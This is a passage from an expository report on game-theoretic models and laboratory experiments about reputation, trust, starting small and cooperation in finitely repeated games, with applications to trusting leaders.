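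The trust game gives a simple version of that moment (again an original calculation). Suppose L = 1 and g = 2 throughout, but with four rounds left the stakes for both sides are ten times as high as in any other round. An opportunist whom people trust in that round gets 20 by betraying. Honouring that trust brings 10, then at most 1, 1 and 2 in the three remaining rounds, for a total of at most 14. The opportunist therefore betrays for certain, as in a last round, so trusters will rely on the leader there only if the leader's reputation is at least 0.5. With equal stakes, 0.0625 would be enough.

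Rising stakes have the opposite effect. If an opportunist is sure of being trusted again, betraying now at stakes S brings 2S, while honouring trust now and betraying in the next round at stakes S′ brings S + 2S′. Waiting is better unless the stakes will fall by more than half. In Case A the last truster's reluctance produces such a fall, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 is worth 1, half of what betrayal brings today.

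This is a problem for the common advice to start small, trusting a stranger with little at first and more later, so that a bad partner is exposed while the damage is slight. The summary of a research grant, listed by Grantome, describes how a party that would not gain from long-term cooperation can be led to cheat early, and gives arms-reduction treaties as an example of agreements that are rarely made all at once. But rising stakes draw out only someone for whom keeping faith is a burden, and an opportunist who profits from each honoured round has no such burden. If a patient opportunist lost S by honouring a round instead of earning S, they would betray now as long as the next round's stakes were less than one and a half times as high. Any opportunist would wait for a jump like the one in Case B, where betrayal is suddenly worth 500 times as much.

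The economist Joel Watson has studied this most closely, for partnerships in which the two sides set the stakes together and each is unsure of the other. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) shows that only the equilibrium in which partners start small passes a strong test of whether they would want to renegotiate. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) finds that under the arrangements that serve the partners best, the stakes generally grow over time, good and bad types separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies a trust game in which the truster alone sets the level of each project and does not know how much the other would gain from betrayal.

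That result about pessimism is encouraging, and much stronger than anything in Case A, where a principled leader is nearly always refused. But the result depends on the partners being able to choose stakes as small as they like and raise them at their own pace. If the decisive power comes all at once, they cannot do that for the most important step.

Starting small can also test a partner's ability. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) considers buyers who place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to find out whether it can handle a large one. A trial tests ability better than honesty, because a supplier can postpone cheating until the large order but can't postpone failing at work it is unable to do.

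### Why people might choose a large last round

In the cases above, the large last round is a given, but *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows that people may create one on purpose, even in a game with a known end.

In their model, an adviser knows whether the state is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, and reports to a decision-maker, who then picks a number. The adviser and an unbiased decision-maker both want the number to match the state, while a biased decision-maker wants it to be higher by b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the number picked and the number they wanted, weighted by that period's stakes. The adviser divides a fixed total of stakes between the periods.

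In an original example based on their formulas, there are two periods, b = 1, and a 30 per cent chance that the decision-maker is unbiased. A biased decision-maker who acts on the bias in the first period gains 1 per unit of stakes, but then gets no useful advice and loses 0.25 per unit in the second. They will hold back only if the second period counts at least four times as much as the first, so the adviser puts 80 per cent of the stakes in the second period. A biased decision-maker then acts fairly in the first period three times in seven. A fair decision raises the chance that the decision-maker is unbiased from 30 to 50 per cent, which is just enough for the adviser to keep telling the truth.

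In the second period, every remaining biased decision-maker acts on the bias. The adviser has therefore chosen to face an even chance of exploitation with 80 per cent of the total stakes at risk. Atakan and colleagues find that with more periods, the stakes can stay very small for a long time and then climb quickly towards the end. They also find that a greater conflict of interest makes the stakes start lower and grow faster.

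The adviser accepts this because a biased decision-maker with good information is still better for the adviser than one with none. In the trust game, however, betrayal leaves the truster worse off than refusing to trust, and in Case A the loss from betrayal is 99 times the gain from honoured trust. The model explains how a relationship can sensibly come to have its largest stakes at the end, but that doesn't make it a good idea for people who could be ruined at that point.

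### What people do when the stakes shift

*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) tested the effect of moving stakes between rounds. In the experiment, 110 students at the University of Wisconsin each played 20 two-round prisoner's dilemmas, never meeting the same partner twice. In each round, a player could either pull some points to themselves or push three times as many to their partner. The points available to pull always added up to 10 across the two rounds, and a computer varied how many of them were in the second round.

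| Share of stakes in the second round | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated in the second round | Average joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Joint earnings could range from 20, if both always defected, to 60. They were highest when the second round was worth about one and a half to two times as much as the first. Putting all the value into either round gave about 25.

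The row for 90 per cent, where the second round carried 90 per cent of the stakes, is the closest to a large last round. Nearly four in five players cooperated in the first round, and about one in twelve did so in the second. Across all the games in which both rounds had something at stake, 72 per cent of players who had just cooperated with each other defected in the second round (calculated from the paper's counts). Players cooperated in the first round partly as an investment, as in the theory, and partly because they had little to lose. The students were more willing to cooperate whenever less was at stake. When the second round carried only 10 per cent of the stakes, more of them cooperated in that round than in the first.

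The simplest 1982-style model does not fit these figures. Andreoni and Samuelson point out that if players were either selfish or committed to tit-for-tat, first-round cooperation would jump from low to high at one split of the stakes and stay level on either side. Instead, it rose steadily. They explain this with a model in which people differ by degrees in how much they like to cooperate and how sure of the other player they need to be. In such a population, the number of people who pretend to be cooperative rises gradually as the final prize grows.

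In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, a follow-up by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019), players proposed the split and the computer picked one of each pair's two proposals. The share of players who tended to put more of the stakes in the second round rose from 36 per cent at the beginning of the 20-game sessions to 54 per cent by the end. At fairly even splits, players who made proposals also earned about 19 per cent more in the later games than players whose split the computer had drawn at random. This seems to be partly because proposals carried information. In the later games, players were more likely to cooperate when they could tell that their partner had also asked for a fairly even split. A leader's willingness to take power in small steps might be informative in the same way, at least until opportunists learn to ask for small steps too.

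Raising trust gradually does not always help. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) had 684 students play trust games with a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round. They avoided a known last round because trusters generally have less reason to raise the stakes as fewer rounds remain. In some games trusters could choose low, medium or high trust, and in others only high trust or none. One partner in eight was a computer that always honoured trust.

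In the basic version, pairs achieved 33 per cent of the possible joint gain when trusters could start small and 46 per cent when they could not. Starting small clearly helped only when trust paid less and three of the eight partners were computers that always betrayed. Pairs then achieved 13 per cent with the option to start small and 1 per cent without it. Kartal and colleagues conclude that small steps help when the risk would otherwise stop people from trusting at all, and can waste time when it would not. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues, 2008) reports mixed results from an earlier experiment on investments that grow step by step.

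In the basic version of Kartal and colleagues' game, the students whom others trusted honoured low trust in the first round 59 per cent of the time and high trust 24 per cent of the time. They were less trustworthy overall when trusters could start small. In theory, a selfish partner in this game may honour low trust to earn a better reputation, but betrays as soon as the truster moves up to the medium level. Trusters who stopped at that level lost less than they would have at the high level, because they were still holding back the highest level of trust.

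## What "principled" has to mean for the result to hold

The results so far rely on two kinds of principled player. The one in the prisoner's dilemma always plays tit-for-tat, and the one in the trust game is a leader who honours trust in every round. People might also call a leader principled who likes dealing honestly, or who has kept their word so far because nobody has offered them enough to break it. These four players change the game in different ways, and some hardly change it at all.

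### Always keeping faith, returning it, and enjoying it

In the prisoner's dilemma, a small chance that a player always cooperates has no effect, because others would exploit such a player and an opportunist gains nothing by imitating one. In the trust game, a small chance that the leader always honours trust is enough to sustain cooperation. The truster can only rely on the leader or refuse, and the best response to a leader who always honours trust is to rely on them, so an opportunist has a reason to imitate one. If the truster could also cheat the leader, the leader would need a reputation for retaliating.

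Kreps and colleagues also tried a milder assumption. In the second model of their 1982 paper, nobody follows a fixed rule, but a player may be someone who enjoys mutual cooperation. This player gets a payoff of 1 from mutual cooperation and a smaller payoff, a, from defecting against a cooperator. Cooperating alone still gives them a negative payoff, b. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.5, they would cooperate in a single round only if they thought the other player was at least 71 per cent likely to cooperate (an original calculation).

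Suppose that only Row might be such a person, and both players know that Column is an opportunist. Column will defect in the last round (n = 1) whatever has happened before. Row expects this, so even a Row who enjoys cooperation defects in self-defence. At n = 2, neither player can affect what the other will do at n = 1, so they both defect there too, and the induction runs back to the first round just as it would without any doubt about Row. Kreps and colleagues report the same result for any doubt that concerns only one player's stage payoffs. The induction fails if Row might instead be bound to tit-for-tat, because such a player copies Column's previous move even in the last round, so Column's choice at n = 2 still affects what Row does at n = 1.

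If each player thinks the other may enjoy cooperation, the outcome of the last round is no longer fixed. Two players who do enjoy it would cooperate in that round if each had become confident enough that the other does too, which gives an opportunist a reason to act like one of them. Kreps and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which both sides cooperate until the last few rounds and treat a single defection as proof of opportunism. But the game also has equilibria without lasting cooperation, and excluding implausible beliefs does not eliminate them. Even two players who were certain that they both enjoyed cooperation would need to expect it of each other, which the paper calls "boot-strapping".

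The trust game suits this type better because the leader moves second, after the truster has already relied on them, and so doesn't need to protect themselves. A leader who prefers honouring trust to betraying it will therefore honour it even in the last round, so doubt about the leader's payoffs can be enough to sustain trust. Similarly, the "strong" chain store fights in each town because it gains from fighting there.

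How much satisfaction the leader gets from honouring trust now matters. If honouring trust brings a payoff of 1 plus private satisfaction worth 5, the leader will do it when betrayal would bring 2 but not when betrayal would bring 1,000. In every ordinary round, where betrayal would bring only 2, this leader behaves exactly like someone who would never betray anyone.

### Faith up to a price

The next example, an original calculation, leaves out strategic imitation, so leaders break faith for the first prize that exceeds their threshold rather than waiting for a larger one. Suppose that 5 per cent of leaders would never break faith, 45 per cent would do so only for a prize above 10, and the remaining 50 per cent would do so for 10 or less.

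People watch a leader pass up every prize up to 10, which rules out the last group. Of the original 100 leaders, that leaves 5 who would never break faith and 45 who would do so only for a larger prize. The chance that this leader would never break faith has risen from 5 to 10 per cent. If a prize of 1,000 then appears, and it is enough to tempt all 45, the leader takes it nine times in ten.

A longer record at the same stakes doesn't help. Passing up a prize of 10 a hundred times shows no more than passing it up once, because every leader with a price above 10 would do the same. Only a larger prize can reveal anything new here, whereas in the endgame of the equal-stakes trust game each honoured round raised a leader's reputation. If 30 of the 45 leaders in the second group had prices below 100, passing up a prize of 100 would raise the 10 per cent to 25 per cent. To reach the 99 per cent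 that the last truster in Case A requires, all but about one in 900 of the second group would have to have taken an earlier prize.

The nine-in-ten figure depends on everyone in the second group having a price below 1,000. If half of them had higher prices, the leader would take the prize only 45 per cent of the time. People who trust a leader for resisting small temptations are therefore guessing how prices are spread above the range they have seen, a guess that may be reasonable but that the leader's record does not support.

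Strategic imitation makes the record even weaker evidence. A leader who would otherwise break faith for 3 will also pass up 10 if they expect a chance at 1,000. If some of the bottom group do this, the share of leaders who would never break faith, among those who pass up 10, is between 5 and 10 per cent. If all of them do, it stays at 5 per cent, as in Case B.

*Trust and Betrayals* studies an endless trust game in which everyone has a temptation of this kind. A leader gets 1 by betraying trust and 1 − θ by honouring it, and only the leader knows θ, which is always above zero. A patient leader with a high θ can gain a good deal from the others' uncertainty. Suppose θ is either 0.2 or 0.6 and the trust threshold t is 0.5. If everyone knew θ was 0.6, this leader could average at most 0.4 a round. If people think it might be 0.2, the limit rises to about 0.62 (an original calculation from the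 theorem). A leader whose θ is 0.2 can average at most 0.8, whether or not the others know θ.

Trust then exists even though every leader can be tempted, but leaders sometimes betray it. In the equilibria that are best for the leader, a leader whose θ is neither the lowest nor the highest possible honours trust just often enough to make trusting worthwhile, which is half the time when t is 0.5. People might accept this from someone who sells them meals or repairs, but they could not accept it from a leader who would ruin them with a single betrayal.

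### When everyone knows the truth

Most of the 1982 models need someone to believe that a principled player may exist. Kreps and colleagues show that even this belief is dispensable, as long as people are unsure what others know. They imagine four possible states of the world, and state 4 is almost certainly the true one:

| State | Is Row bound to tit-for-tat? | What Column knows | What Row knows |
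|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure about Row | Knows that Column is unsure |
| 2 | No | Unsure about Row | Unsure whether Column knows |
| 3 | No | Knows that Row is an opportunist | Unsure whether Column knows |
| 4 | No | Knows that Row is an opportunist | Knows that Column knows |

In state 2, Column has the same doubt that made an opportunist imitate tit-for-tat in the main model. Row can't tell state 2 from state 3, so Row has to act the same way in both. In state 3, Column isn't fooled but gains by acting fooled, since Row will go on cooperating. Column can't tell state 3 from state 4, so they play along in state 4 too. In state 4, Row knows that Column isn't fooled, but still benefits from pretending because Column rewards it.

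So in state 4 an opportunist imitates a principled player even though the other player knows about the opportunism, and the two cooperate until near the end. Kreps and colleagues point out that one could add further states and layers of knowledge without losing the result. The result fails only if Row's opportunism is common knowledge.

Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the equivalent point about the chain store. Even if every rival knows that the chain would rather not fight, the chain may still fight to impress them if each is unsure whether the others know it. Kreps and Wilson call common knowledge of the chain's payoffs a very strong assumption for any real case.

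A leader's colleagues might similarly all think the leader is an opportunist, but each keep cooperating because they don't know who else thinks so. If someone said so in a meeting, nobody would learn anything new about the leader, yet the cooperation could collapse. Until then, an outsider who saw them cooperating might wrongly conclude that they believed the leader was acting in good faith.

### Who chooses the types?

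This makes the theory look too flexible. A theorist can add a small chance that a player follows tit-for-tat and get cooperation, or a small chance that a player is unconditionally kind and get none. Kreps and Wilson suspected that by choosing the right small uncertainty "one can get out of a game-theoretic analysis whatever one wishes". They had no proof, and they admitted that game theory doesn't help with that choice. Rosenthal had proposed estimating directly how rivals would respond to a fight, which Kreps and Wilson thought too ad hoc. But they conceded that their own approach only moved the ad hoc assumptions from people's behaviour to people's information.

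Fudenberg and Maskin supplied the proof four years later. Even with the simple crazy players described earlier, selfish players could cooperate in just one round out of ten, for an average of 0.1, because each fears that the other may be committed to that pattern. For two players, the main theorem extends this to any average payoffs above what each could be forced to accept, including payoffs below those of the one-shot equilibrium. Its proof uses a more elaborate crazy type. Through most of the game, if either player departs from the pattern, both hold each other's payoffs down for a while and then return to it. A transitional phase follows, and in the final phase a crazy player punishes anyone who broke the pattern during the transition. The last two phases need only a fixed number of rounds, so they hardly affect the average in a long game.

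Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an equilibrium by the kind of irrationality it needs, rather than abandoning the approach. A small chance that someone always keeps promises seems easier to believe than a small chance that someone insists on cooperating in every tenth round. But that is a judgement about people, so it has to come from outside the model.

Fudenberg and Levine's bound answers part of the objection because it holds whatever other types people imagine. But it guarantees only a patient player's payoff, not how they behave.

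In the earlier worked example of the finite trust game, t = 0.5 and there is a 5 per cent chance that the leader always honours trust. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the leader is committed to honouring trust until the last round and betraying it then. The last truster will now refuse everyone, because even after ruling out all the opportunists they would see only a one-in-three chance of being honoured. The game therefore effectively ends a round earlier, and until then 15 per cent of leaders are reliable instead of 5 per cent. Opportunists start to betray with four rounds left instead of five (an original calculation). The extra type barely changes early conduct, but it prevents trust in the last round. If the last truster could not refuse, this leader would betray them just as an opportunist would.

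### Can ordinary motives produce a committed type?

Committed types may also be less arbitrary than they look. Payoffs that make tit-for-tat the best choice depend on the whole history and can't be a sum of payoffs from separate rounds. The simplest changes to the stage payoffs produce only players who cooperate in every round or defect in every round. But Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, prove that more complicated uncertainty about stage payoffs can reproduce any committed type.

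A "twin" can replace the tit-for-tat player. The twin is free to do anything and maximises the sum of their stage payoffs, but doesn't know what those payoffs are. The twin believes that a small part of the payoffs depends on choosing the right move, which they haven't yet identified, and a much larger part on a reward that the other player controls. They expect that reward in the last round if they have followed tit-for-tat until then. By the last round, the other player's moves have also taught them which move is right, and it is the one tit-for-tat prescribes. Following tit-for-tat is therefore their only reasonable plan.

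Weinstein and Yildiz have to add more types of player to give the twin these beliefs, but the added types can be extremely unlikely. Suppose Column thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a tit-for-tat Row. In the new game, two ordinary opportunists might meet with probability 94.9 per cent, and an ordinary Column might meet the twin with probability 4.995 per cent, leaving about 0.1 per cent for everything else (calculated from their formula). The twin still acts only on that remote possibility, because they think their actions won't affect their own payoff if the other player is ordinary. The ordinary players face the same uncertainty as before and have the same equilibria.

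The construction needs fairly large doubts about payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz also prove that if it is common knowledge that the payoffs are close enough to those of the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect throughout, however long the game. With a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, defecting brings 0.5 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so "close enough" means that every payoff differs from its stated value by less than 0.25 (this report's calculation). A leader who is slightly less greedy than usual would not count as a principled type here. In the tit-for-tat model, by contrast, even a tiny chance that a player is committed is enough to sustain cooperation if the game is long.

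A second, more serious limit is that the twin must not know their own payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz leave open how much of the result holds if players do know them. They show that the result doesn't require irrational players, but their twin is a strange model of integrity, because the twin keeps to a rule while waiting to find out what is good for them.

The *Supplement to "Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games"* (2016) adds that a researcher who observed many plays of the same game could hardly tell the two kinds of player apart. In the example above, the predicted frequencies of outcomes would differ by only about one part in a thousand. This holds for a fixed game, but if the stakes changed, a player bound to a rule would keep to it, while one acting on their payoffs and beliefs might not. In the price example, a leader's record at ordinary stakes likewise doesn't show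 whether they would keep to the rule if the stakes changed.

### When fear of a bad leader harms a good one

In the models so far, doubt about a leader's type has usually helped and at worst had no effect. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a case in which such doubt destroys trust between people whose interests are identical.

*Lecture 10* (Wolitzky 2024) sets out the model, in which motorists come one after another to a mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants exactly what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made but not whether the cars needed them. If customers were certain the mechanic was good, they could always hire the mechanic and get the right repair.

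Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a customer, the wrong one costs 2, and customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces the engine half the time and a bad one always does, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Customers will stay away once the probability that the mechanic is bad is above two-thirds. After seven replacements in a row that probability is 56 per cent, and after an eighth it would be 72 per cent (an original calculation).

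Now suppose the eighth car needs a new engine. A good mechanic who replaces it will lose all future business. Doing a tune-up instead cheats this customer but proves that the mechanic isn't the bad type. If that proof brings steady business, a good mechanic whose discount factor δ is above 0.75 prefers to do the tune-up. The eighth customer foresees this. They would get a tune-up from a good mechanic and a new engine from a bad one, whatever the car needed, so they expect to lose 0.5 with either type and don't come in. A seventh replacement would therefore end the mechanic's business, so the same reasoning applies to the seventh customer, and so on back to the first.

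Wolitzky shows that a sufficiently patient mechanic is never hired in any equilibrium where customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that condition, customers may hire the mechanic occasionally, but a good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as δ approaches 1. Patience therefore hurts the mechanic, although it protected the firm's reputation in the product-choice game.

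According to *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008), such games have two things in common: people can decline to take part, and anything the expert might do to make taking part worthwhile has some chance of looking like the work of a bad type. The paper gives doctors, stockbrokers and the International Monetary Fund as possible examples. Letting later customers learn how earlier repairs turned out solves the problem only if that information is perfectly accurate.

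A small chance that a mechanic is truly committed to always making the right repair does not solve the problem either. With the payoffs above, customers would always come in if more than a third of mechanics were like this. But if both committed types are rare, the honest ones have to outnumber the bad ones by a huge factor, which grows without limit as both types become rarer. Ordinary good mechanics cause the problem, because they can still distinguish themselves from bad ones only by making the wrong repair.

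The plain trust game avoids this because everyone can tell an honoured promise from a betrayal. Some of a leader's decisions are harder to judge. Suppose a crisis occasionally requires a leader to take emergency powers, and a would-be autocrat would take them with or without a crisis. If the public can't tell whether the crisis was real, each justified use makes the leader look worse. A well-meaning leader who is close to losing the public's trust may then refuse powers that the public needs them to use. People who foresee this have a reason not to choose that leader.

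Advisers can face a similar problem even in a two-round game. In a model by Stephen Morris that Wolitzky describes, a good adviser shares the listener's aims and a bad one wants the same action whatever the truth. If both care much more about the second round than the first, their first-round advice contains no information, because both would make any recommendation that made them look good, whether or not it was true.

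Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses are avoidable when all the parties have long-run objectives. A motorist who comes once has no reason to risk a bad repair so that later motorists can learn about the mechanic. A customer who will be back, or a board that will work with the same leader for years, can accept that risk to learn something useful for later dealings.

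## What experiments found about the last rounds

Experiments on these games began in 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two economists play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) traces the later research. People usually cooperate for much of the game and stop near the end, as the 1982 models predict.

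Other explanations predict this too. Some people may cooperate because they care about the other player or about fairness. Others may not think more than a few steps ahead, or may follow a rule of thumb such as "cooperate until round eight" and adjust it with experience. The useful experiments change something for which these explanations predict different results.

### Lending to borrowers who may be honest

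Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, turned the trust game into a lending game and set the prior probability that a borrower was principled. One borrower met eight lenders in turn. Each lender knew the borrower's record and could lend or refuse, and a borrower who got a loan could repay or default. To represent the principled type, the experimenters gave some borrowers payoffs that made repaying the better choice. The share of these borrowers was 33 per cent in one set of sessions, 10 per cent in another and zero in a third.

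*Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (Schmidt 1994) gives the payoffs for the 33 per cent sessions. A lender got 10 units for refusing a loan, 40 if the borrower repaid and −100 if the borrower defaulted. An ordinary borrower got 10 without a loan, 60 for repaying and 150 for defaulting. Compared with refusing, a lender could gain 30 or lose 110, so the trust threshold t was 110/140, or 0.79. By the rules for the trust game, an ordinary borrower should then repay for certain in the first three rounds and start defaulting at random in the fourth (this report's calculation).

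Ordinary borrowers did default more often as the end approached, but they started defaulting later and repaid more often than the theory predicts. Lenders also occasionally lent to someone who had already defaulted, which should never happen in equilibrium.

Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders arrived with a "homemade" prior, a belief that about 17 per cent of ordinary borrowers would repay anyway. In the 33 per cent sessions, this raises p to about 0.44 and delays the first defaults by one round. A similar prior fitted the 10 per cent sessions and even those with no honest borrowers.

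That agreement rests on an estimate that used only the first round in which many borrowers defaulted. Schmidt re-estimated the homemade prior from every round of 444 games, and the best-fitting value ranged from 7 per cent in some sessions to 55 per cent in another. Without a homemade prior, the theory fitted the sessions with no honest borrowers worse than coin tosses would. With one, it did much better than a model in which people lend and repay at fixed rates regardless of what has happened before. So people did respond to reputations, but the prior that best explains their behaviour varies too much between groups to be applied to a new one.

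Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a harder test, using a six-round version with the payoffs above and then lowering what an ordinary borrower gained by defaulting. The trust-game solution implies that borrowers should behave as before, but that lenders in the endgame should lend less often than the 64 per cent implied by the original payoffs.

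People's behaviour changed in the opposite direction to both predictions, which supports the earlier doubt that real people would trust more when the temptation to cheat is greater.

A fixed homemade prior does not make the theory fit the data either. When Schmidt fitted one to these data, the best estimate was 6 per cent with the original payoffs and 30 per cent when borrowers gained less by defaulting. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that many people repay unless they would gain enough by defaulting. More of them would then repay when the gain is smaller, and lenders would be right to expect this. If so, the prior people bring to a game with small temptations will be too high for a game with a very large one.

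### Partners, strangers and programmed players

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied whether people could build a reputation. Each person made 200 choices. One group, the "partners", played 20 games of ten rounds and changed partners only between games. The "strangers" changed partners after every choice. Two more groups played ten-round games in which the other player might be a computer programmed to play tit-for-tat, with a chance of 50 per cent in one group and 0.1 per cent in the other.

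The *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by Embrey and colleagues summarises the results. People cooperated most when they had an even chance of playing against the computer, and least when they were strangers. By the end of the session, more than 60 per cent of players in each of the three groups with ten-round games cooperated in the first round. More than half still cooperated for at least six rounds, but fewer than 10 per cent did in the last round.

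The effect of the 50 per cent chance supports the reputation model, because the experimenters changed only p. As the model predicts, the 0.1 per cent chance made no significant difference compared with the partners group. In the alternating game that Cox and colleagues solved, with the same payoffs and ten rounds, no one will cooperate unless the prior is at least about 0.4 per cent (an original calculation). Cooperation in these two groups therefore depended on something the participants brought to the experiment.

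The strangers had no reputation to protect, yet some of them kept cooperating, and their cooperation did not decline over 200 single rounds. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the population contains a significant number of altruists and that the reputations in the other groups were "well-deserved". Altruism and reputation are compatible explanations here, because if some people cooperate out of altruism, others have a reason to believe that principled players exist, and opportunists have someone to imitate.

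A 1996 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues also found evidence of both altruism and reputation. Thirty people each played two ten-round games, and 20 per cent cooperated in the last round of the first game and 27 per cent in that of the second. Cooper and colleagues concluded that neither explanation could account for everything they saw. When they looked at individuals instead of averages, only a quarter had played as the reputation model predicts, according to Cox and colleagues.

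Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey reached a similar view in 1992 with the centipede game. Two players take turns to stop the game or let it continue. A player earns more by stopping now than if the other player stops next, but less than by stopping at their own next turn. By backward induction, the first player should stop at once. Even after ten games, fewer than 10 per cent did so, and in a longer version fewer than 2 per cent did. Most people learned to stop earlier, but a few never stopped despite many chances.

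McKelvey and Palfrey could explain most of this by assuming that a small proportion of players were altruists and that the others had reason to imitate them. Their model also allowed for mistakes, and Schmidt notes that it needed biased beliefs much like a homemade prior. A model this flexible can fit the data without ruling out simpler explanations.

### Rules that people learn slowly

If people learn backward induction from experience, they should defect earlier each time they play the whole game. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found this in 1986 with 25 games of ten rounds. On average, players intended to start defecting in round 9.2 in the 13th game and in round 7.4 in the 25th. In Andreoni and Miller's partners group, however, the first defection came later with experience, moving from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last.

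Embrey and colleagues explained this conflict by reanalysing the raw data from five earlier studies, with 340 participants, and running a new experiment. In the experiment, 212 students at New York University each played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, with either an easy or a difficult set of payoffs. On a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, a lone defector got a = 2 and a lone cooperator b = −1.42 in the easy version, compared with 4 and −2.83 in the difficult version.

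To compare such games, they asked how sure a player must be that the other will play Grim, if the only alternative is that the other always defects. In a game of N rounds, playing Grim beats always defecting if this probability is above

−b/(N − a − b).

More rounds increase the gain from successful cooperation but not the loss from one betrayal, so the required probability falls. In the next table, the probabilities are original calculations and the other figures come from the experiment. Arrows show the change from games 1–15 to games 16–30.

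| Game | Probability needed | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

Researchers had often supposed that people cooperate more in long games because they cannot reason back through so many rounds. The games in the two middle rows test this explanation. The difficult eight-round game takes twice as many steps of reasoning as the easy four-round one, but both require the same confidence in the other player. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. People seem to have weighed the possible gain from cooperating against the possible loss, and the length of the game mattered mainly because it changed that comparison.

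In every study with games of four or more rounds, people learned a threshold rule, which is to cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, then defect for the rest of the game. In the older studies, 52 per cent of play fitted such a rule in the first game and 79 per cent in the last. Beginners often defect early and then try to restore cooperation, so learning the rule removes many early defections. People who already use the rule learn to defect one round before they expect their partner to. The first change delays the average first defection and the second brings it forward, so a study can find either trend, depending on its payoffs and how long it runs.

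In the easy eight-round game, Embrey and colleagues separated the two by looking only at pairs in which both players cooperated in the first round. Among these pairs, the most common round for the first defection did move earlier, by about one round for every ten games played.

The researchers then estimated how each student learned and simulated 1,000 games. By the end of the simulation, more than 80 per cent of players in the easy eight-round game still cooperated in the first round, although the rate was slowly falling. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. Removing the most cooperative people from the simulation made only a limited difference, which suggests that committed types did not account for most of the cooperation.

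The students' beliefs also changed a great deal from one game to the next. This suggests that a player's prior depends more on recent partners than on a settled view of human nature. It doesn't contradict the 1982 model, which describes a single game and takes the prior as given.

### A minority that keeps cooperating

Thirty games take about an hour and a half, which may be too short to see where learning ends. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 113 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Over 20 weekdays, the 94 who finished each played up to 400 ten-round games, with a randomly chosen anonymous partner for every game. On the scale used above, a was 2 and b was −1.

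For about a week, defections moved earlier in the game, as Selten and Stoecker would have expected. But from the seventh day to the last, the distribution of first defections did not change significantly from one day to the next.

The reason seems to be that 36 of the 94 did not join in. In at least 80 per cent of their games during this stable period, they were still willing to cooperate to the end with any partner who did the same. This cost them money, since they earned less than the others every day from the second day onwards. In a survey afterwards, 38 people said they had played this way, including 33 of the 36.

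A rough calculation shows why a minority this large would stop the unravelling. Suppose 40 per cent of players never defect first, and all opportunists plan to start defecting in the same round. With n rounds left, an opportunist who defects one round before the others gets 2 and nothing afterwards. One who waits until the last round gets n + 1 from a faithful partner and, on average, 0 from an opportunist, for an expected 0.4 × (n + 1). With four rounds left, this is also 2, so defecting first no longer gains anything. The opportunists should therefore stop defecting earlier once they reach round 8. In the experiment, the round in which they began defecting settled at an average of 8.2.

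By the same calculation, cooperation would unravel back to the first round if fewer than about 18 per cent of players were faithful. In Mao and colleagues' own simulations, where players learn from experience and choose with some randomness, the critical share is nearer 10 per cent. With 40 per cent faithful players, cooperation lasted for all 4,000 simulated games. This is the mechanism of the 1982 model, except that the principled players really exist and the opportunists learn how common they are.

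Not all of the 36 were principled in the sense of following a rule regardless of temptation. Some said they cared about the other player, or mentioned fairness or guilt. Others thought cooperation would pay in such a long study, and a few gave no reason. Self-interest may have mattered more than in most experiments, because each daily session drew on fewer than 60 people. Any two of them would have met about seven times, though without knowing it.

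Early behaviour also made the faithful group look larger than it was. Many people who seemed fully cooperative on the first day later began to defect in the last round, and then in earlier ones. One explained that "it became evident that I was only being cheated over and over again". Some had started with generous motives rather than pretending, and then changed their minds. A model with fixed types leaves out this possibility.

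### When players can see the past

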